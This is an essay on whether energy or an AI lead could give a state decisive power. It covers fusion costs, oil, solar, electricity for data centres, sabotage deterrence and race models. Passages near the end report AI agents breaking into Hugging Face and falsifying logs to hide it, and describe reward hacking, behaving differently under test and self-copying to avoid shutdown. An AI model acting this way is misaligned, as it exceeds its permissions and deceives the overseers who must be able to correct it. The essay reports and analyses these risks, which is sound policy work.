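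Fusion forecasts have often been too optimistic. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that John Nuckolls, who proposed the laser method some sixty years ago, had expected about 1,000 joules of laser energy to be enough, but it took two million.

### From one reactor to a tenth of the grid

Suppose SPARC works and American companies then build a reliable one-gigawatt fusion plant. Americans use about 4,200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), so a tenth of that is 420. A one-gigawatt plant that runs 90 per cent of the time produces

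1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 7.9 TWh a year

To supply a tenth of its electricity, the United States would need about 53 one-gigawatt fusion plants, or about 133 at ARC's planned size of 0.4 gigawatts. Companies would have to find sites, win local approval, train operators and build factories for magnets and other parts that hardly anyone makes today. Opening five one-gigawatt plants a year would be fast for a new kind of reactor, and at that rate, reaching a tenth would take more than ten years after the first commercial plant opened.

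Nuclear fission took decades to become a major source of American electricity. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened 15 years later at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Fission did not supply a tenth of the country's electricity until about 1977. France started later and built reactors under licence from the American company Westinghouse. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government ordered dozens of similar ones, and by 1990 they provided about three-quarters of France's electricity. That gave France cheaper and more secure electricity than many of its neighbours had, but it did not become more powerful than the United States.

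Fusion fuel would cost very little, but fuel is already a small part of what a fission plant costs, and most of the rest is construction. Repaying a 30-year construction loan at 7 per cent costs about 8 per cent of the amount borrowed each year. For a one-gigawatt plant that costs $6 billion to build, that is $480 million a year, or $61 for each megawatt-hour (a thousand kilowatt-hours) it sells.

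| Construction cost per kilowatt | Loan payments per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| $3,000 | $30 |
| $6,000 | $61 |
| $12,000 | $122 |

These figures leave out the cost of staff, repairs and replacing neutron-damaged parts. American wholesale electricity has recently sold for roughly $40 to $50 a megawatt-hour. The two newest American fission reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $16,000 a kilowatt of capacity, far too much to compete at that price. ITER says nobody can yet estimate what fusion electricity will cost.

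A modern gas plant burns about $25 of fuel per megawatt-hour when gas costs $4 per million British thermal units. A fusion plant with free fuel would save that $25, but every extra $1,000 per kilowatt in construction cost would add about $10 per megawatt-hour. Fusion would therefore beat gas only if it cost at most about $2,500 more per kilowatt to build and its other running costs were similar.

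Even a large fall in the price of electricity would have only a modest direct effect on national power. Americans spend about $500 billion a year on electricity, less than 2 per cent of GDP, and much of that pays for wires rather than generation. Halving the bill would save them less than 1 per cent of GDP. Cheap power would also encourage new uses, such as making fuel from air and water, which might eventually matter more than the savings. As with steam power in Britain, many firms would have to invest and change how they work.

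### Oil and the limits of owning it

The Royal Navy changed from coal to oil just before the First World War. A ton of oil holds about 40 per cent more energy than a ton of good coal, and oil-burning ships could refuel at sea and needed far fewer stokers. In 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, ordered a class of fast battleships that burned only oil. The United States laid down an oil-burning battleship the same year, so Britain gained little from being early.

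Switching from coal to oil made the British fleet stronger, but it also left the country more vulnerable, because Britain mined its own coal and had to import oil. To secure a supply, the government bought a majority stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, in 1914. In 1917 German submarines sank so many tankers that the Admiralty told its battleships to limit their speed to save fuel.

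Oil is the best example of an energy lead that lasted for decades. The United States produced more than half of the world's supply in most years from the early 1900s to 1950. It supplied about six billion of the seven billion barrels that the Allies used between December 1941 and August 1945. Germany had to make fuel from coal, and by late 1944 its air force was too short of petrol to train enough pilots.

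But the United States did not control its rivals by controlling their fuel. Japan was buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States when Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941. Japan then decided to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and, in December, attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet out of the way. The embargo weakened Japan in the long run, but it also hurried Japan into war.

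The United States lost its power over the oil market as domestic demand caught up with production. When Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and Britain during the 1967 war with Israel, American wells made up the difference and the embargo failed. By 1973 the wells were producing at full capacity, and the next embargo helped quadruple the price of oil.

The shale boom began in about 2008, when American companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock to release oil and gas. American crude production rose from 5 million barrels a day to more than 13 million by 2024, and the United States became the largest exporter of liquefied natural gas. The added oil meant it could impose tough sanctions on Iran's oil in 2012 with less risk of a shortage. After Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe, the United States supplied nearly half of the liquefied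 gas that the European Union imported in 2023.

Shale gave the United States more freedom to act, but Americans still pay world prices for oil because their producers sell to whoever pays most. Petrol reached $5 a gallon in June 2022, and the next month President Biden flew to Saudi Arabia hoping for more oil, but in October Saudi Arabia and its partners cut production. The United States could help Europe survive the loss of Russian gas, but it could not stop the war in Ukraine.

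Other countries knew how fracturing worked but mostly failed to repeat the American shale boom. By some estimates China has more recoverable shale gas than the United States, yet American wells produce about thirty times as much. Chinese deposits are deeper and more broken up, and China lacked the thousands of small drilling firms, private mineral rights and existing pipelines that helped in Texas and Pennsylvania. This kind of energy lead can last because it depends on geology and a large industry rather than a secret. Fusion would depend much less on geology, so rivals could probably copy it more easily than they copied shale.

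### Solar panels and batteries

China dominates the manufacture of solar panels and batteries, though it invented neither. Bell Laboratories in New Jersey made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Researchers in Britain, the United States and Japan developed the lithium-ion battery, and Sony sold the first ones in 1991. Chinese companies bought German production equipment for solar cells, sold panels into subsidized European markets and kept building larger factories. According to the International Energy Agency, China now has more than 80 per cent of the world's manufacturing capacity at every main stage of solar panel production. It also makes about three-quarters of the world's battery cells.

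Scale matters because manufacturers learn by producing. The price of solar panels has fallen by about a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price to about 11 per cent of what it was. The company that produces most learns fastest, wherever the original discovery came from. If an American laboratory invented a better battery tomorrow, most of the battery factories, suppliers and experienced engineers would still be in China.

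China's dominance in solar panels and batteries gives it some power, but less than oil gives its exporters. A country that loses its oil supply runs short within months, whereas solar panels last 25 years or more, even if their maker stops selling them. An embargo on panels would slow new installations but leave existing ones running. Batteries give China more leverage, since foreign carmakers and armed forces need a steady supply. In October 2025 China announced export controls on some advanced batteries and graphite materials, then suspended them the next month as part of a truce with the United States.

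Buyers have received much of the benefit of Chinese solar manufacturing. The manufacturers lost billions of dollars in 2024 after competing on price, while customers in Pakistan and elsewhere got very cheap panels. China's largest gain may be at home, where the panels help it generate more electricity than any other country.

### Electricity as a limit on AI

The strongest argument that cheap energy could bring decisive power depends on AI. Data centres need huge amounts of electricity, so a country with plenty of it might train and run more AI than its rivals. China generates far more electricity than any other country. The table gives official figures for electricity use and the International Energy Agency's 2025 estimates for data centres. Generation is a few per cent higher than use because of losses.

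| Terawatt-hours a year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All electricity, 2025 | about 4,200 | about 10,400 |
| Growth over 2024 | about 100 | about 500 |
| Data centres, 2024 | about 180 | about 100 |
| Expected growth in data centres by 2030 | about 240 | about 175 |

China's electricity use grew in one year by more than the 53 fusion plants would supply. That increase was nearly three times the extra electricity its data centres should need by 2030. Data centres in the United States would need as much extra electricity as about 30 one-gigawatt plants would produce running 90 per cent of the time. US electricity demand had barely grown in the 15 years before 2020.

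The problem for American AI companies is therefore mainly how long it takes to get electricity. They wait years for a grid connection, gas turbine manufacturers have long backlogs, and residents oppose new power lines and data centres. Some companies have installed gas turbines beside their buildings rather than wait. For several years, a fusion breakthrough would not shorten these delays, since CFS hopes to put its first electricity on the grid only in the early 2030s.

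For AI data centres, the availability of electricity matters much more than its price. A one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $50 billion, most of it for chips, or $10 billion a year spread over five years. Electricity to run it constantly, at $60 a megawatt-hour, costs about $0.5 billion a year, or 5 per cent of the total. Free electricity would therefore let the same budget pay for only about 5 per cent more computing.

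China used more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2025 but had far less AI computing power, mainly because it was short of advanced chips. Electricity can make up for some of that shortage. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a large Huawei system delivers 1.7 times the computing of Nvidia's comparable system while using about four times the power. China can supply the extra electricity, but it still has to manufacture the chips, and Huawei's system needs more than five times as many as Nvidia's.

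Suppose American companies can buy enough chips in a year to use 20 gigawatts but can connect only 15, while Chinese companies have chips for 5 gigawatts and more than enough power. If the chips are equally good, the United States adds three times as much computing as China. A breakthrough that ended the American electricity shortage would raise that to four times. The same breakthrough in China would add nothing, because every Chinese chip already has power. A severe enough shortage could end the American lead, but in this example, American connections would have to fall by two-thirds before the two countries were level.

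The balance would change if Chinese factories learned to make advanced chips in large numbers. Electricity would then be scarcer than chips in both countries, and China could expand its supply faster, using solar panels, coal plants and power lines it already knows how to build.

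## How rivals would respond, and what limits the leader

A rival that expects to fall far behind can attack, sabotage or bargain while it is still strong enough for any of these to work. Even if rivals did nothing, the leader's own companies, allies and voters could hold it back, or it could lose control of its AI.

### Why a threatened rival might act first

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that because war is costly, there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why governments fight anyway. The first is that each side hides its weaknesses and exaggerates its resolve, so the two disagree about who would win. The second is the **commitment problem**. A state whose power is growing can promise to treat its rival fairly later, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is stronger. The rival may then prefer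 to fight while it still has a chance.

Suppose two equally strong states share something worth 100, and each holds 50. A war would give the winner everything, but each side would suffer losses of 10. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each, and both prefer peace. Then one state starts to gain a lead that will let it take everything. It offers to leave its rival the 50, which both would prefer to a war. But if p is the chance that the leader later breaks this promise, waiting is worth 50 × (1 − p) to the rival. If p is above 20 per cent, the rival does better by fighting now, although neither side has misjudged the other or wants a war.

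The result is different between nuclear powers. If a war would do 60 in damage to each side, fighting is worth −10, and the rival does better by waiting even if it would then be certain to lose everything. A rival that can still retaliate is also unlikely to lose everything, because the leader would be risking its own cities. The danger arises when an AI lead threatens to remove the rival's second-strike capability. The rival's leaders might think subjugation as bad as nuclear war, and they would know they would soon be unable to resist.

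In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually begin with a strong state that expects a deep and unavoidable decline. His best-known case is Germany in 1914, whose generals thought they could beat Russia then but not after it finished rearming in about 1917. Many historians give more weight to other causes of that war. Copeland adds that when there are only two great powers, a declining one may attack even if it is no stronger than its rival, because it has no third power to fear.

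Copeland's theory applies to the United States as well as to China. While China might act because it saw the American lead widening, the United States might act because it saw that lead about to disappear, as some of Truman's and Eisenhower's advisers wanted to do when the Soviet Union was building its first bombs.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this fear to keep the peace. Its plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state considering an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and so would not try. Rivals could secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply, or in the extreme case bomb the building.

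One argument is that rivals have a reason to sabotage the leader's AI project whether or not it succeeds, because losing control of the AI would endanger everyone and keeping control would threaten the survival of other states. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* asks readers to imagine Beijing on the verge of superintelligence and consider how the United States might reasonably respond. Americans who would want to sabotage that project should expect Chinese leaders to feel the same about an American one.

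*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines this comparison between threats of sabotage and nuclear deterrence. A government would know if nuclear weapons had hit its cities, and it would have little left to lose by retaliating. But to carry out a threat of sabotage, it would have to attack a nuclear-armed state that had not yet attacked anyone, based on an intelligence estimate.

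**Visibility.** Satellites can show a data centre's size and rough power use, but not what its chips are computing. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often misleading. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise this problem in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued the same year that MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or deterrence by threat of sabotage) would need clearer limits on what states may do before it could deter anyone. The natural limit is the point where AI starts to improve itself rapidly, but even AI companies can't say exactly when they will cross it. The CIA misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic test by several years, and a nuclear test is far easier to recognize than rapid self-improvement.

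To overtake the leader through sabotage, a rival has to delay it by more than the length of its lead. China trails the United States by about seven months, so an attack that delayed American companies by three months would leave them four months ahead. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them within months. An AI company can keep copies of a model in several places, so a strike on a data centre would destroy computing power but not the model. The United States also has about five times as much AI computing power as China and can more easily spare a few sites. Sabotage would therefore work better against the country that is behind than against the leader.

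**Escalation.** No country has bombed a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme to stop it from getting ahead. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. In a 2025 RAND working paper, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash judge a preventive attack over AI much less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues do.

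In the earlier example, whether sabotage is worthwhile depends heavily on how the leader would retaliate. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of removing the danger, and retaliation would cost the rival 2. Sabotage is then worth trying if p, the chance that the leader would take everything, is above 8 per cent, well below the 20 per cent needed for war. If retaliation would cost 10, p has to be above 40 per cent. Mild retaliation therefore encourages sabotage, while harsh retaliation is a less believable threat but makes any attack more dangerous.

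Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war is likely at present, partly because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government that could see a rival's AI improving itself rapidly might accept a serious risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The government would lack such evidence early on, and once it had the evidence it might have only weeks to act. They also worry that an AI race would raise the stakes in any crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

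Covert sabotage is much more plausible than war. It could delay a leader by months, and repeated attacks could delay it longer, but a leader with many data centres could probably keep going. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience, and rejects the idea that great powers should threaten to attack each other over AI.

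### Whether racing defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, as racing governments believe, rivals have a strong motive to attack before the leader wins. The technology would also be so powerful that its makers could lose control of it, or a small group could use it to take over the winning country. If superintelligence would not be decisive, coming second matters much less.

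This argument is strongest against an open race for superintelligence and weaker against a government's pursuit of better AI for ordinary military and economic reasons, since AI could be very valuable without being decisive. A government may also expect to win before its rivals understand what is happening. And if it thinks the other side will race regardless, it faces most of the same dangers whether it races or not.

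Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when pausing would be in a state's own interest. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. Pausing means developing the technology more slowly and safely, so one state still wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C, where W is the size of the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1.

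A state that expects its rival to pause will also pause if

C ≥ (W × L × (1 − e^(−B))) / r − 1

Here r is the chance of catastrophe (0.15), and L is the chance that the state would lose if both made the same choice. B measures how much racing helps, and it is larger when the outcome depends less on luck. Take two evenly matched states in a contest where the winner takes all, so that W is 1, L is 0.5 and B is 1.5. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The formula then gives

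(1 × 0.5 × 0.777) / 0.15 − 1 = 1.6

Each state will therefore pause alongside its rival if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If it thinks the ratio is at least 8.9, it will pause even if its rival races. The table applies the same formulas to other cases.

| Situation | Both race if C is | Middle range of C | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|
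| Evenly matched, winner takes all | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: they race or pause together, depending on trust | Above 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, but a safe loss is worth 0.3 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9: the same | Above 5.9 |
| Evenly matched, winner takes all, outcome less predictable | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2: the same | Above 2.2 |
| One state has an 88% chance of winning, winner takes all | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the follower races | Above 3.6 |

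The middle range matters most for evenly matched states, because both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone. Diplomacy could then decide whether they pause or race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would gain by breaking an agreement to pause, so trust alone would not be enough to sustain it.

The results depend heavily on the 15 per cent figure, which comes from the paper's reading of surveys of AI researchers. If a government puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks racing would help just as much, C has to be about 38 before it will pause alongside an evenly matched rival. Someone who puts any weight on human extinction might accept a much higher figure. But a president who expects the technology to stay under control would race, and the model assumes that both governments see the danger in the same way.

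Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear of losing control is rising. They cite polls in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Public opinion has had little effect on policy so far. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

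The model also treats the contest as a single choice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models it as a series of interactions between the United States and China. This is more realistic because each side can respond if the other breaks an agreement.

### Promising restraint

A leader could try to solve the commitment problem by convincing its rivals that it would not use its lead to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States might reassure rivals who fear "trampling", the use of AI to threaten another country's survival.

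To see war as worthwhile, rivals would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use it to trample them. If a Chinese leader put these chances at 30, 50 and 50 per cent, each assuming the previous ones hold, the overall chance would be 7.5 per cent, below the 20 per cent at which war became worthwhile in the earlier example. Lowering any of the three would help to keep the peace, so rivals would not need complete reassurance.

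Patell and Guest describe a difficulty with promises about AI that they call the power shift problem. A penalty that restrains the United States today may not restrain a far richer and stronger one. A government could promise restraint in public, so that breaking its word would be embarrassing, but American voters might not punish it for a broken promise that benefited them. Other countries usually punish a promise-breaker by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant country would care much less about that.

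The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that governments change. Rivals may trust the current president and still fear the next one, or fear what absolute power would do to the current one. Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, illustrated the problem in November when he told Xi Jinping that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as both of them stayed in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

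Patell and Guest think the most convincing measures would make trampling difficult or impossible, not just embarrassing. They discuss designing hardware so that AI systems cannot gain certain abilities and, more speculatively, placing safeguards in escrow. Such measures are technically hard, a rival would have to be able to check them, and the leading government would have to give up some of the power that made the lead attractive. Patell and Guest answer that a war with a near-equal would hurt the United States more than giving up that power, and point out that during the Cold War it sometimes chose nuclear forces that made war less likely over forces that might have won one.

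### Strategies for an uncertain race

*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power if AGI arrives. It finds that AGI would not automatically make the country that built it dominant. Jeffrey Ding reached a similar conclusion about earlier general-purpose technologies, though Stokes is writing about a technology that does not yet exist.

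*A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (Chessen, RAND, 2026) compares seven typical strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration. Chessen argues that each relies on unsettled assumptions and can fail in its own way. Acceleration, for example, makes sense if the leader can keep both its lead and its control of the technology, and a moratorium makes sense if each side can check that the other has stopped. A government that commits to one strategy too early may bet on a false assumption, and one that commits too late may lose its options. He proposes a strategy he calls Freedom of Action, in which the United States builds and secures an advantage while keeping other choices open.

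The weakness of this strategy is that rivals cannot easily tell it from acceleration, because a country that builds more data centres to preserve its options looks much like one that is trying to win. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts less weight on being ahead. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however fast the technology develops. These defensive measures should frighten China less, and they would still be useful if China took the lead.

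### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release.

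Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China had objected, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The talks have therefore not slowed the competition over chips.

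The incident channel addresses a real danger. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who warned that if agents broke into a Chinese power company, it would be unclear how Washington could convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack.

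But a government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows. He says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

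In Fearon's terms, the channel could prevent a war that begins with a misunderstanding. It would do nothing about the commitment problem, because neither government has promised to limit its lead or agreed to inspections. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Companies, allies and voters

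Private companies own the strongest American AI systems. The Defense Department can buy access, and in 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But it cannot count on every company or its staff to agree to every use. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. In a war, the government could use emergency powers to compel a company to cooperate, but it would be harder to make talented researchers do their best work.

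Rivals may not see much difference between American companies and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. Private ownership can therefore make an American lead harder for the government to use without making China fear it less.

A leader also depends on its allies, especially if it needs a bloc to produce more than half of world output. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes the chips. Segal writes that the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to gain an advantage in some part of the AI industry so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing. In *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ahmed and Chorev think most countries now want to reduce such dependence.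 Allies can object to a partner's dominance without changing sides. France was an American ally, but it built its own atomic bomb, first tested in 1960, partly because it did not want to rely on American protection.

Voters can slow a leading country by opposing data centres, as American communities have done, or by demanding safety rules. China's government faces less open opposition, but it depends on companies that want foreign customers, and it also worries about AI it cannot control.

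Safety work also takes time. If a leader that is seven months ahead stops for three months to fix a dangerous fault while its rival continues, its lead shrinks to four months. At the recent pace of progress, its AI could then handle tasks only twice as long as the rival's, instead of about three times as long. A fault that took seven months to fix would eliminate the lead.

### Losing control

All of these limits apply to a leader whose AI does what the leader wants. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state in a race could lose control of its AI altogether, in which case its lead would be useless to it. A superintelligent system with its own goals might dominate both its makers and other countries.

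Developers could lose control of an AI system even if it were not conscious or hostile. Developers train AI by rewarding results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers also cannot easily tell why a system behaves well, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. Advanced systems can often recognize tests and sometimes behave differently in them. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a very capable system might copy itself to other computers or persuade people to help it.

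This evidence shows that today's AI systems sometimes break rules and conceal it, but not that a superintelligent system would seize power. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat.

A race would increase the risk of losing control of AI, because developers who skip safety work move faster. If several countries or companies are close to superintelligence, the least careful may get there first, even if all the others are cautious. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control if the alternative seemed to be losing to a rival.

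Rivals also have a reason to help each other, because no government gains if another country's superintelligence escapes. A country that finds a way to keep AI under control therefore has a strong motive to share it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent people from using nuclear weapons without authorization. Sharing AI safety methods would be harder where they also made the AI more useful, because the recipient would gain more than safety.

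Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, though the evidence is mixed. In 2025 the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But Alibaba's plans are not government policy, and Beijing has publicly emphasised spreading AI through the economy. Rendall and colleagues fear that if Washington insists that a race is under way, Beijing may decide it has to join.

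### Whether a lead buys time for safety

People who want the United States to stay well ahead often cite safety as one reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the greatest risks come from a tight race, in which each side abandons caution for fear that the other will get there first. He says a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it by slowing down to make its AI safe, then negotiate a safety agreement from a strong position. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, gave a more traditional reason in a 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, saying that American leadership in AI was fundamental to national security.

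The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports Aschenbrenner, since it suggests that a lead could make the leader more willing to pause, though the follower less so. In a winner-takes-all contest between equals, a state pauses while its rival races only if a catastrophe would be at least 8.9 times as bad as winning would be good. For a state with an 88 per cent chance of winning, that threshold falls to 1.4 times. But the follower will join a paused leader only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good, compared with 1.6 times between equals.

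Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires several things to go well. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose a war that did only tolerable damage. The American government would have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they doubt that the current administration would. They also warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator in the United States.

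In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that speeding up AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Greater clarity about what AI can do would reduce the risk of a war in which each side had misjudged the other, but it could increase the risk of a war that began because a rival correctly saw that it was about to lose its means of retaliation.

How much a lead helps with safety also depends on how long the safety work takes. If making superintelligence safe takes several years, leads like those seen so far would be too short, and the United States would need China to slow down too.
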